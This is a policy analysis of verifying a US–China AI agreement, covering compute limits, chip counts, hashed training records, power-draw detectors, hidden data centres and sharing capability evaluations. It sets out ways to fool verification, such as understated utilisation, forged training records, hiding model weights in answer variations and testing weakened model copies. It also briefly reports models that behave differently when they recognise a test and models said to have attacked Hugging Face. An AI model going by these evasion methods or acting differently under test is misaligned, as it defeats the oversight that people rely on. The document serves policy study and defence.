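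Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI finds this circular. China can't credibly threaten to strike American developers for crossing a line if it needs inspections to see them cross it. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the two countries kept sabotaging each other's AI programmes without stopping either one. As the illustration showed, unreliable sabotage also makes disclosure riskier, because a rival may hold back until it is certain.

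MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres. Outsiders can observe these activities more easily, and a state that spots a violation still has time to respond.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs free of controls. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to enforce. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

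A limit like this gives each country a standard for judging what the other discloses. If Washington only announces that M took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, Beijing has to work out how threatening that is. If both countries have agreed to stay below 10²⁴ operations, a verified figure of 5 × 10²³ shows that the United States is keeping its promise. That promise is also easier to believe than one about how Washington would behave once it was dominant, because it covers what American developers are doing now, while China can still respond.

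In the illustration, disclosure alone changes only what the rival knows, while a limit lowers the chance of a breakthrough. If a limit cut that chance from 40 percent to 5 percent, the rival would expect to lose 5 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. Verified reports that the leader was obeying the limit would keep the rival's estimate low. A report of a violation would still alarm the rival, but the leader could avoid such a report by obeying the limit.

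The United States would have to give up a great deal. M's training run was at least a hundred times larger than the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI and risking leaks of sensitive information through verification. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. A government that hardened its labs to preserve a lead is unlikely to give up that lead just to make its disclosures more reassuring.

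These limits, like the notice threshold in M's package, would go out of date as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues propose letting the parties change the limits and restricting research into algorithms, partly to slow those improvements. But China would have to trust that American researchers weren't secretly working on more efficient methods, which is harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

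Disclosure can still help without such an agreement. If Beijing wrongly believed that an American breakthrough was close, a verified report could remove its reason to attack, even if the United States accepted no limits on training. An agreement matters most when Beijing's fears are accurate, because then accurate information alone will not calm it.

An agreement also makes verification more important. Delaney warns that a state that doubts its rival's compliance will be tempted to break out of the agreement first. An error in a voluntary report on M might leave Beijing with a slightly wrong estimate of the American lead, but a missed violation could let one country pull ahead while the other was still holding back. Inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run before it produced a model that made the agreement irrelevant.

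## Checking claims about computing power and training without exposing weights

The package for model M declares that its training took between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. China would want to test that figure, and the United States would want the test to reveal nothing about M's weights, data or methods. Most plans for doing both build on the procedure in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit designed the procedure for governments that had agreed on rules for training, but it can also test a voluntary declaration. Inspectors count the developer's chips. The developer commits itself to a record of the training run without showing it. A facility that both sides trust then repeats small pieces of the run to check the record.

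China would care most about the upper limit. A developer can prove that it used at least 10²⁶ operations by producing a genuine record of them. To prove that it used no more than 3 × 10²⁶, it has to convince inspectors that the record is complete, and a government that wanted M to look less impressive would leave some operations out.

### Counting the chips

A chip count sets a ceiling on how much training a site could have done:

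operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a run actually achieves. It is well below 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an Nvidia H100), and runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The total is

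10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶,

so the site couldn't have gone much above M's declared range in that time. If the developer says M took 2 × 10²⁶, it still has about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to explain. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping for this, in which the data centre lists everything its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret run.

The ceiling depends heavily on the utilisation figure. A developer that reported 30 percent but achieved 50 percent would hide about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in those 90 days, which is enough to train another frontier model.

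On a site visit, inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the developer's list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Nor do inspectors have to look at every chip. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, so a single chip can show that a run took place. Suppose the run occupied a share *u* of all the chips, each chip saves *f* fingerprints a day, and inspectors check a period of *T* days. To find evidence with probability *p*, they have to sample about

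log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *u*(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

chips in each period. Shavit works this out for ten million H100s, each saving a fingerprint every ten days on average. A month-long run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 0.5 percent of them, and inspectors who wanted a 90 percent chance of catching it would have to sample about 6,000 chips a year. For a run of 10²⁵ they would need about 77,000. With chips three times as fast, that rises to 232,000, which Shavit thinks would keep about 232 inspectors busy. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

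A developer can cheat by leaving chips off its list or by moving chips between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers some remote checks, such as live video tours that an auditor directs. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

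A count exposes no weights or methods, but it reveals the sites' locations and sizes to the rival, information that M deliberately left out of its package. Shavit suggests that a worried developer could remove the storage from the sampled servers before sending the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

### Committing to a record without showing it

While training M, the developer keeps a record of the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors receive only a hash of each part, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. Changing even one digit in the file changes the hash completely, so the developer can't swap in a different record later without inspectors being able to detect it.

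Hashes hide large files very well but short inputs less well. If the developer hashed a single setting, such as the number of layers in M, an inspector could hash every plausible number until one matched. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number to the setting before hashing it.

A hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since the developer handed the hash over, so the record could have been false from the start. Shavit would make false records harder to create by having the developer commit to its code and data before training begins, when it can't yet know what weights the run will produce or when the chips will save their fingerprints. This works less well for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data is generated during the run.

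The fingerprints on the chips tie the record to real hardware, but only if the chips' software can be trusted. A state with unlimited physical access to its own chips could probably defeat their protections. Shavit argues that such attacks usually leave physical damage, which inspectors can look for on the chips they sample. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### Re-running random pieces of the run

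An inspector picks a stretch of the run at random, say from checkpoint 4,000 to checkpoint 4,001. The developer loads the starting checkpoint, code and data into a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

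The two sets of weights won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If *W* is the recorded checkpoint and *W*′ the repeated one, the inspector accepts the segment when the distance between them is below a small tolerance:

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers who use another company's service to train a model. The check uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records and a numerical tolerance to confirm that the calculation was right.

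Random checks catch widespread lying quite cheaply. If 1 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of segments. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to catch a developer that falsified one segment in a thousand.

Longer segments take more computation to re-run. If M took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer saved 100,000 checkpoints, re-running 300 segments would take 6 × 10²³ operations. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, again at 40 percent utilisation, would finish in about 17 days. But if each checkpoint is ten terabytes, the developer has to store a million terabytes. Saving only 10,000 checkpoints would cut the storage to a tenth but lengthen the re-running to nearly six months.

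If one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 random checks have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. A developer could exploit this by training secretly for months and then declaring the result to be the starting point of M's run. Every later segment would be genuine. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring each run to start from random weights generated by a known formula, so that the inspector can generate them too. Inspectors should therefore always check the start of the run and choose the other segments to check at random.

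Inspectors could also face a more elaborate forgery. Researchers have produced false records that passed an earlier scheme called proof of learning, which aimed to show who had trained a model. The problem Shavit addresses is harder, because a state knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Nobody had a provably secure method when Shavit wrote. Inspectors would have one advantage, because the developer has to hand over its hashes before it knows what tests they will run.

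Even an accurate record of M's training can understate the computation behind it. If M was trained on millions of answers generated by a larger model, N, M's record would not include the operations used to train N, so inspectors would also have to ask where the training data came from.

### Building a facility that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme with two main parts. The first is narrow-purpose hardware in each data centre that would help verify what the AI chips are doing. Two governments that distrust each other can take apart and understand a single-purpose device more easily than a modern AI chip. The second part is a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that would run the checks without exposing either side's secrets, much as information barriers do in nuclear inspections.

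Scher and Thiergart describe one such device, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, perhaps in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also like the much simpler measure of putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The group can still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it can't exchange data with other chips fast enough to join a large training run efficiently.

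Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that inspectors must still check. On those assumptions, they judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. M's developer has already finished training it, so new hardware would arrive too late to monitor that run.

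The shared data centre may be the hardest part to build, because each side would suspect the other of hiding something in the chips. Harack and colleagues recommend transparent infrastructure and secret test content, so both sides could examine the equipment without inspectors revealing their questions. Even so, a state could tamper with a chip during design or manufacture in ways that an inspection might miss.

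### The six layers in Baker and colleagues' plan

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and set out six layers of verification to avoid relying on any one method. Each layer could in principle be sufficient by itself. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
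|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved basic software and log their own work | A state may hack its own chips, and insecure ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure things such as power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for it | Checking also needs re-running in a trusted cluster |
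| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Hostile by nature, and hard for third parties to verify |

Inspectors have to use these layers to establish that the developer did the work it declared, that the work has the claimed properties, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A developer can cheat by deceiving inspectors on just one of these points, so Baker and colleagues treat the system as only as strong as its weakest point. They add that inspectors can skip some points when the claim is narrow. China wouldn't need to search for every data centre in the United States to check that M's declared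 run took place, but it would need to do so to check M's promise to give notice before larger runs.

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. One problem they list is estimating the highest utilisation a given cluster could have reached on a given task, which inspectors need to know before they can rule out the utilisation trick.

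The last row of the table poses a problem for the pairing proposal. If American labs became impossible to spy on, China would lose much of its intelligence layer just as it began to rely on the other five layers. Whistleblower programmes might also suffer, because an American employee who told Chinese inspectors about a hidden model would be giving secrets to a foreign government, unless Washington had agreed to protect such reports.

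### Tests and prototypes from 2026

The most encouraging recent results come from measuring electricity. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used a coil to record the current drawn by AI chips during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (answering users). A detector built only from examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

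The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals, for example by responding only when many chips raise alarms together. A serious weakness of the method is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. The detector would then learn to treat training as permitted and might not flag it later, so inspectors have to supervise the recording closely.

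Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power draw of a whole data centre. Chips that train a model together work in step, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each round of training. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes only two readings a second.

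They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked was wildly varying the amount of work in each round. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. Scher and Thiergart had expected power readings to work poorly against a state trying to cheat. These results are better than they expected, but they come from a simulation, and no hostile government has tried to beat the method on a real site.

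*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also makes progress on re-running, by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour during training with occasional re-runs. In tests on language models of between 100 million and 2 billion parameters (individual weights), the method added very little to the cost of training. Inspectors can also use it to check whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. Liu and Sharma designed it to make scientific claims easier to check, so it still has to be shown to work against a state's forgers and on far larger models.

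Network taps are at an earlier stage. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, but they have not yet tested it in hardware. Inspectors could later pick any hash and ask the developer to account for the data behind it. If a secret run produced a useful model, the developer would struggle to get the results out unnoticed. The design suits sites with more than 100,000 chips, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

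The main leak comes from slight variations in a model's answers, which occur for technical reasons. An operator could hide information in these variations, at about a tenth of a bit per token even after checks. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of the leak, and DeepSeek has already published software for this.

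Two companies have begun working with hardware. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a blog post from the engineering firm Amodo, the firm is building a pilot re-running system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test site on H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes its findings, including failures. A rack holds far fewer than 100,000 chips, but Lucid's site provides the hostile testing that most of these ideas have lacked.

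### What a true compute figure is worth

Even if all of this works and China confirms that M took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, it would learn less about M's capabilities from that figure than it once might have. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

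This is an argument for disclosure, because outsiders had been wrong about a basic fact. But it also makes limits based on compute look badly out of date. M's package includes a promise to give notice of any run above 10²⁷ operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below that threshold by a factor of ten or more.

A low figure could also alarm China, because it would imply that American training methods are more efficient. In the earlier example, Chinese engineers would need 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match M's scores. If M took 2 × 10²⁶, American methods are three times as efficient, which is a lead of 12 months if efficiency triples each year. If M took only 0.8 × 10²⁶, they are 7.5 times as efficient, and the lead is 22 months. An official who thinks of compute as a measure of power would find the smaller number reassuring unless an engineer explained that it implies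 a longer lead.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, contains an early argument about what Kaplan's statement means for verification. The opening post calls it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov is less worried, and points out that the strongest models could have used more compute because Kaplan said only "most". Nesov suggests that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, newer methods could cut this to about 10²⁶. These are guesses, but even on Nesov's view, the amount of computing inspectors have to look for is shrinking quickly.

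Compute figures still have some use. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a country's chip count may be a better guide to its future progress than the size of one training run is to its current model. A verified chip count may therefore be more useful to China than verified training compute, and it is easier to get.

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI, which had proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Unlike compute, it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,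 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers loss to compute alone, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

Checking a loss figure would take far less computing than re-running parts of the training. A trusted cluster would only have to load the weights from the end of pretraining and run them once over a text that both sides chose. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so China can't reproduce the result or compare it with results from Chinese models. Kaplan notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Publishing loss also reveals more to competitors, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the published figures gave them a clearer picture of the company's position.

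Chinese readers noticed Anthropic's figures within hours. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, drew attention to three unreleased models on Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November, the last well ahead of Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic had therefore published, for its own reasons, some of the information about an unreleased model that Beijing would get from M's package, but Beijing has no way to check it.

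### Data centres that nobody declares

Everything so far concerns sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as training needs less computing power.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because it needs large water-cooled equipment that looks odd next to a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and a facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

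At 40 percent utilisation, about 8,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, and satellites do not reliably find sites that small. A developer that trained so slowly would probably finish with an outdated model, so the more realistic danger is a somewhat larger, disguised site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner actively conceals them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

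They also try to trace where the chips went. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, public research has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace all but around a million of the rest, but a million is enough for several hidden frontier projects. New chips are easier to trace because few companies make them, so an agreement to track production would help much more with future sites than with existing ones.

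*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the sea as a hiding place for chips. A state could put 100,000 there, and they would be hard to find once in place, but large training runs need a great deal of hands-on maintenance. A mine would be easier to work in, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

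The United States might find it hard to prove that it has no secret training sites. American companies need permits, power contracts and large workforces, all of which leave public traces, but China would worry more about a secret government project. Even a complete, accurate and verified account of model M would not rule out that model N is being trained at such a site.

### New openings for theft and sabotage

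Verification can weaken the security it is meant to accompany. Re-running carries the greatest risk because the trusted cluster has to hold real checkpoints of M, and one from late in the run would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. The cluster needs to report only whether each segment passed, so 300 checks produce 300 bits, while the weights fill terabytes. A strict cap on outgoing data would stop the weights from leaking through the official channel, but it would not stop a hidden transmitter or an inspector who carried out a copy. The United States could put the cluster inside M's SL5 site, though China would then have more reason to doubt the results.

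In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the hashes travel to the inspectors along an optical fibre, and a splitter sends a copy of the light to the developer, who can check that nothing else is leaving. But the verification device also receives and re-sends all traffic between the data centre and the outside world, so a fault or a hidden switch in it could cut the site off. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also shut chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

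Passive sensors can't interrupt anything, but they may reveal too much. The attack that Gladstone AI described used power readings to reconstruct a small model's architecture, and a sensor that lets inspectors confirm a chip is training might also reveal something about how the training is done. A slow meter on the whole building probably reveals much less than a coil on each chip, so there is good reason to prefer the meter even if it is less accurate.

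Declared sites could also become targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases to each other despite the same risk, and they suggest deterrence and physical protection as remedies. The comparison slightly understates the risk, since engineers built missile silos to survive an attack, while a data centre depends on cooling equipment and power lines in the open. An inspector who sees which of these matter most gains information a saboteur could use.

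Hashes allow the two governments to put off the most dangerous step, the re-running. Shavit urges companies to start logging and publishing hashes of their large training runs, which needs no inspectors or new hardware. A developer could do this for the model after M, store the full record under its own guard, and leave the re-running until both sides had a facility they trusted. China would have to wait for its proof, perhaps for years, but the developer would already have committed to its account of the training run.

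## Sharing capability evaluations with a rival government

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which is closer to what a rival government worries about than the amount of compute used to train it. Suppose two American models each took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but in the same hacking test one breaks into 15 percent of the target networks and the other into 70 percent. A Chinese official who had only the compute figures couldn't tell which model to worry about.

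Scores also distinguish between a model's abilities. The package for model M gives separate score bands for hacking, biology and AI research, so Beijing could learn that M is exceptional at AI research and ordinary at biology.

A score of 70 percent on a hacking test means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the targets were, whereas a count of training operations means the same thing in Beijing as in San Francisco. Training also ties up chips and electricity for months, which inspectors can measure. A test may take an afternoon on a few machines, so a false score is easier to produce than a false training record.

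### How a developer can understate a model

A weak model can't do well on hard questions that neither it nor its developer has seen before, so a high score on such a test is good evidence of ability. A low score is much weaker evidence, because a capable model can also fail. This complicates the pairing proposal, since many of the facts that would reassure Beijing are about what the model can't do.

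The crudest trick is to test something other than M. The developer could use a copy saved months before the end of training, a smaller model distilled from M, or a version retrained to do badly on hacking tasks. The score China received would be real, but it wouldn't measure what M can do.

The developer could also test M without trying very hard. Researchers use the word elicitation for the work of getting the best out of a model, which takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks. Retries matter as well. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

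1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 5 percent of single attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Washington could truthfully report a 5 percent success rate even though an attacker willing to try 50 times would probably succeed.

Even a thorough test of M does not cover N, a better model that Washington hasn't mentioned. Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a model's final version could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

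American officials could pass on a misleading score in good faith. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affected its behaviour. If M behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer may not know its true ability either.

### Published scores

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the tests and publishes the results for China to read. Companies already do this in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares system cards to a scheme in which states voluntarily give the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, more information than the rules require. Krawec rates an expanded version for AI as moderately feasible.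 Companies have some motive to take part, because openness may spare them stricter laws, but nobody can force them to.

China can repeat the tests on any model that is on sale, but for M it would have only the developer's word, and a developer can mislead without saying anything false. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The evaluation group METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A Chinese analyst who saw only the public wording might reasonably have guessed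 1.5.

Publishing M's scores reveals less than the other arrangements, because the developer can withhold both the questions and M's answers. But every competitor can read published scores, which is a reason to send them through a private channel even if Washington expects Beijing to pass them on.

### Evaluators inside American companies

A third party could check the developer's claims. The developer lets an outside group use the model and talk to staff, and the group runs its own tests and writes a report. The developer then removes the secrets, and the rival reads the rest. American companies greatly expanded this kind of access in late 2026 to be accountable to the public, not to reassure China, but their experience is good evidence of what outsiders can learn under confidentiality.

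Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto publication.

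METR has already used this access to study how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is one of the items in M's package. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

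Readers have to take much of a capability evaluation on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes it much more useful to a suspicious reader than an evaluator that published only agreeable findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

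The redactions were lighter when METR studied other subjects. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older and weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication but redacted nothing. The heavy redactions came when METR wrote about the pace of AI research, the subject on which China would most want to see the evidence.

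OpenAI gives its outside evaluators narrower access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

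METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample the model at several points during training. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published unusually detailed terms for the pilot. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on every request for further access, though Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation board will receive the complete findings.

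| Evaluators | What they can examine | What the company can remove | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, staff interviews | Any non-public information | Conclusions, and whether they rest on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, monitoring records | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two reports; what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently |
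| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Results for released models only |

Transluce's last restriction would rule out any public statement about M, which runs only inside its developer.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Government testers had far more freedom with Moonshot's Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked with American testers and published within days. The testers didn't need Moonshot's permission, and the company had no right to redact their findings.

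Testers who hold the weights can confirm which model they are testing, try any method of elicitation, and retrain the model if it does not comply. Tricks for making a released model look weak would not work well against them, although they still couldn't see what Moonshot had kept in-house. Hardening is meant to stop China from getting this kind of access to M.

Testing a model quickly doesn't guarantee that the results will be shared quickly, either. The article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that American testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. An official report on M could be delayed in the same way.

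### Why a Chinese evaluator would get less

Anthropic couldn't safely offer a Chinese team the access it gave METR. It redacted METR's evidence because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers", and the Chinese government has close ties to several of those developers. Redaction wouldn't keep the material from an embedded evaluator, who sees it before anyone redacts it. A METR employee who leaked it could be taken to court in the United States, but a Chinese official who took it home would not be. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security concerns, and a Chinese official would be unlikely to pass that screening.

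Beijing could instead read what METR publishes, and it would learn something, including the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. But METR is an American organisation that depends on the companies for access, and Beijing might suspect that Washington could pressure it. Beijing would trust the British institute little more, since it tests Chinese models jointly with the Americans.

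Krawec considers a body modelled on the nuclear agency, to which developers would send confidential lists of their hardware. A similar body could receive test results. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no such body exists and it would need the power to demand information. Its staff would also become a prime target for both countries' spies.

### Chinese tests inside a secure enclave

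China might prefer to test M itself. A secure enclave could in principle allow this without showing China the model. The enclave is protected hardware that runs an agreed computation and certifies the result while hiding the inputs.

1. Both governments examine a short program that loads a model, puts questions to it, marks the answers and prints a score.
2. The hardware certifies that it is running that program and no other.
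3. The developer sends in M's weights and China sends in its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program checks the weights against a hash that the developer handed over earlier, runs the test, prints the score and erases everything else.

Companies already sell or publish designs for parts of this. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a Google system from November 2025 that withholds credentials from a machine until the machine has proved what it is running. It also describes a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025. For model testing, Bucknall and colleagues point to early proofs of concept that keep test data private.

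Rival states would need much stronger assurances about the hardware's security than ordinary customers do. If the machine were in an American building, Beijing would suspect that someone had tampered with the chip that issues the certificate. Putting it in a Chinese building would bring back the risk that engineers there extract the weights. A site that both sides guarded would be better, but the developer would still have to send a copy of M outside its own SL5 facility.

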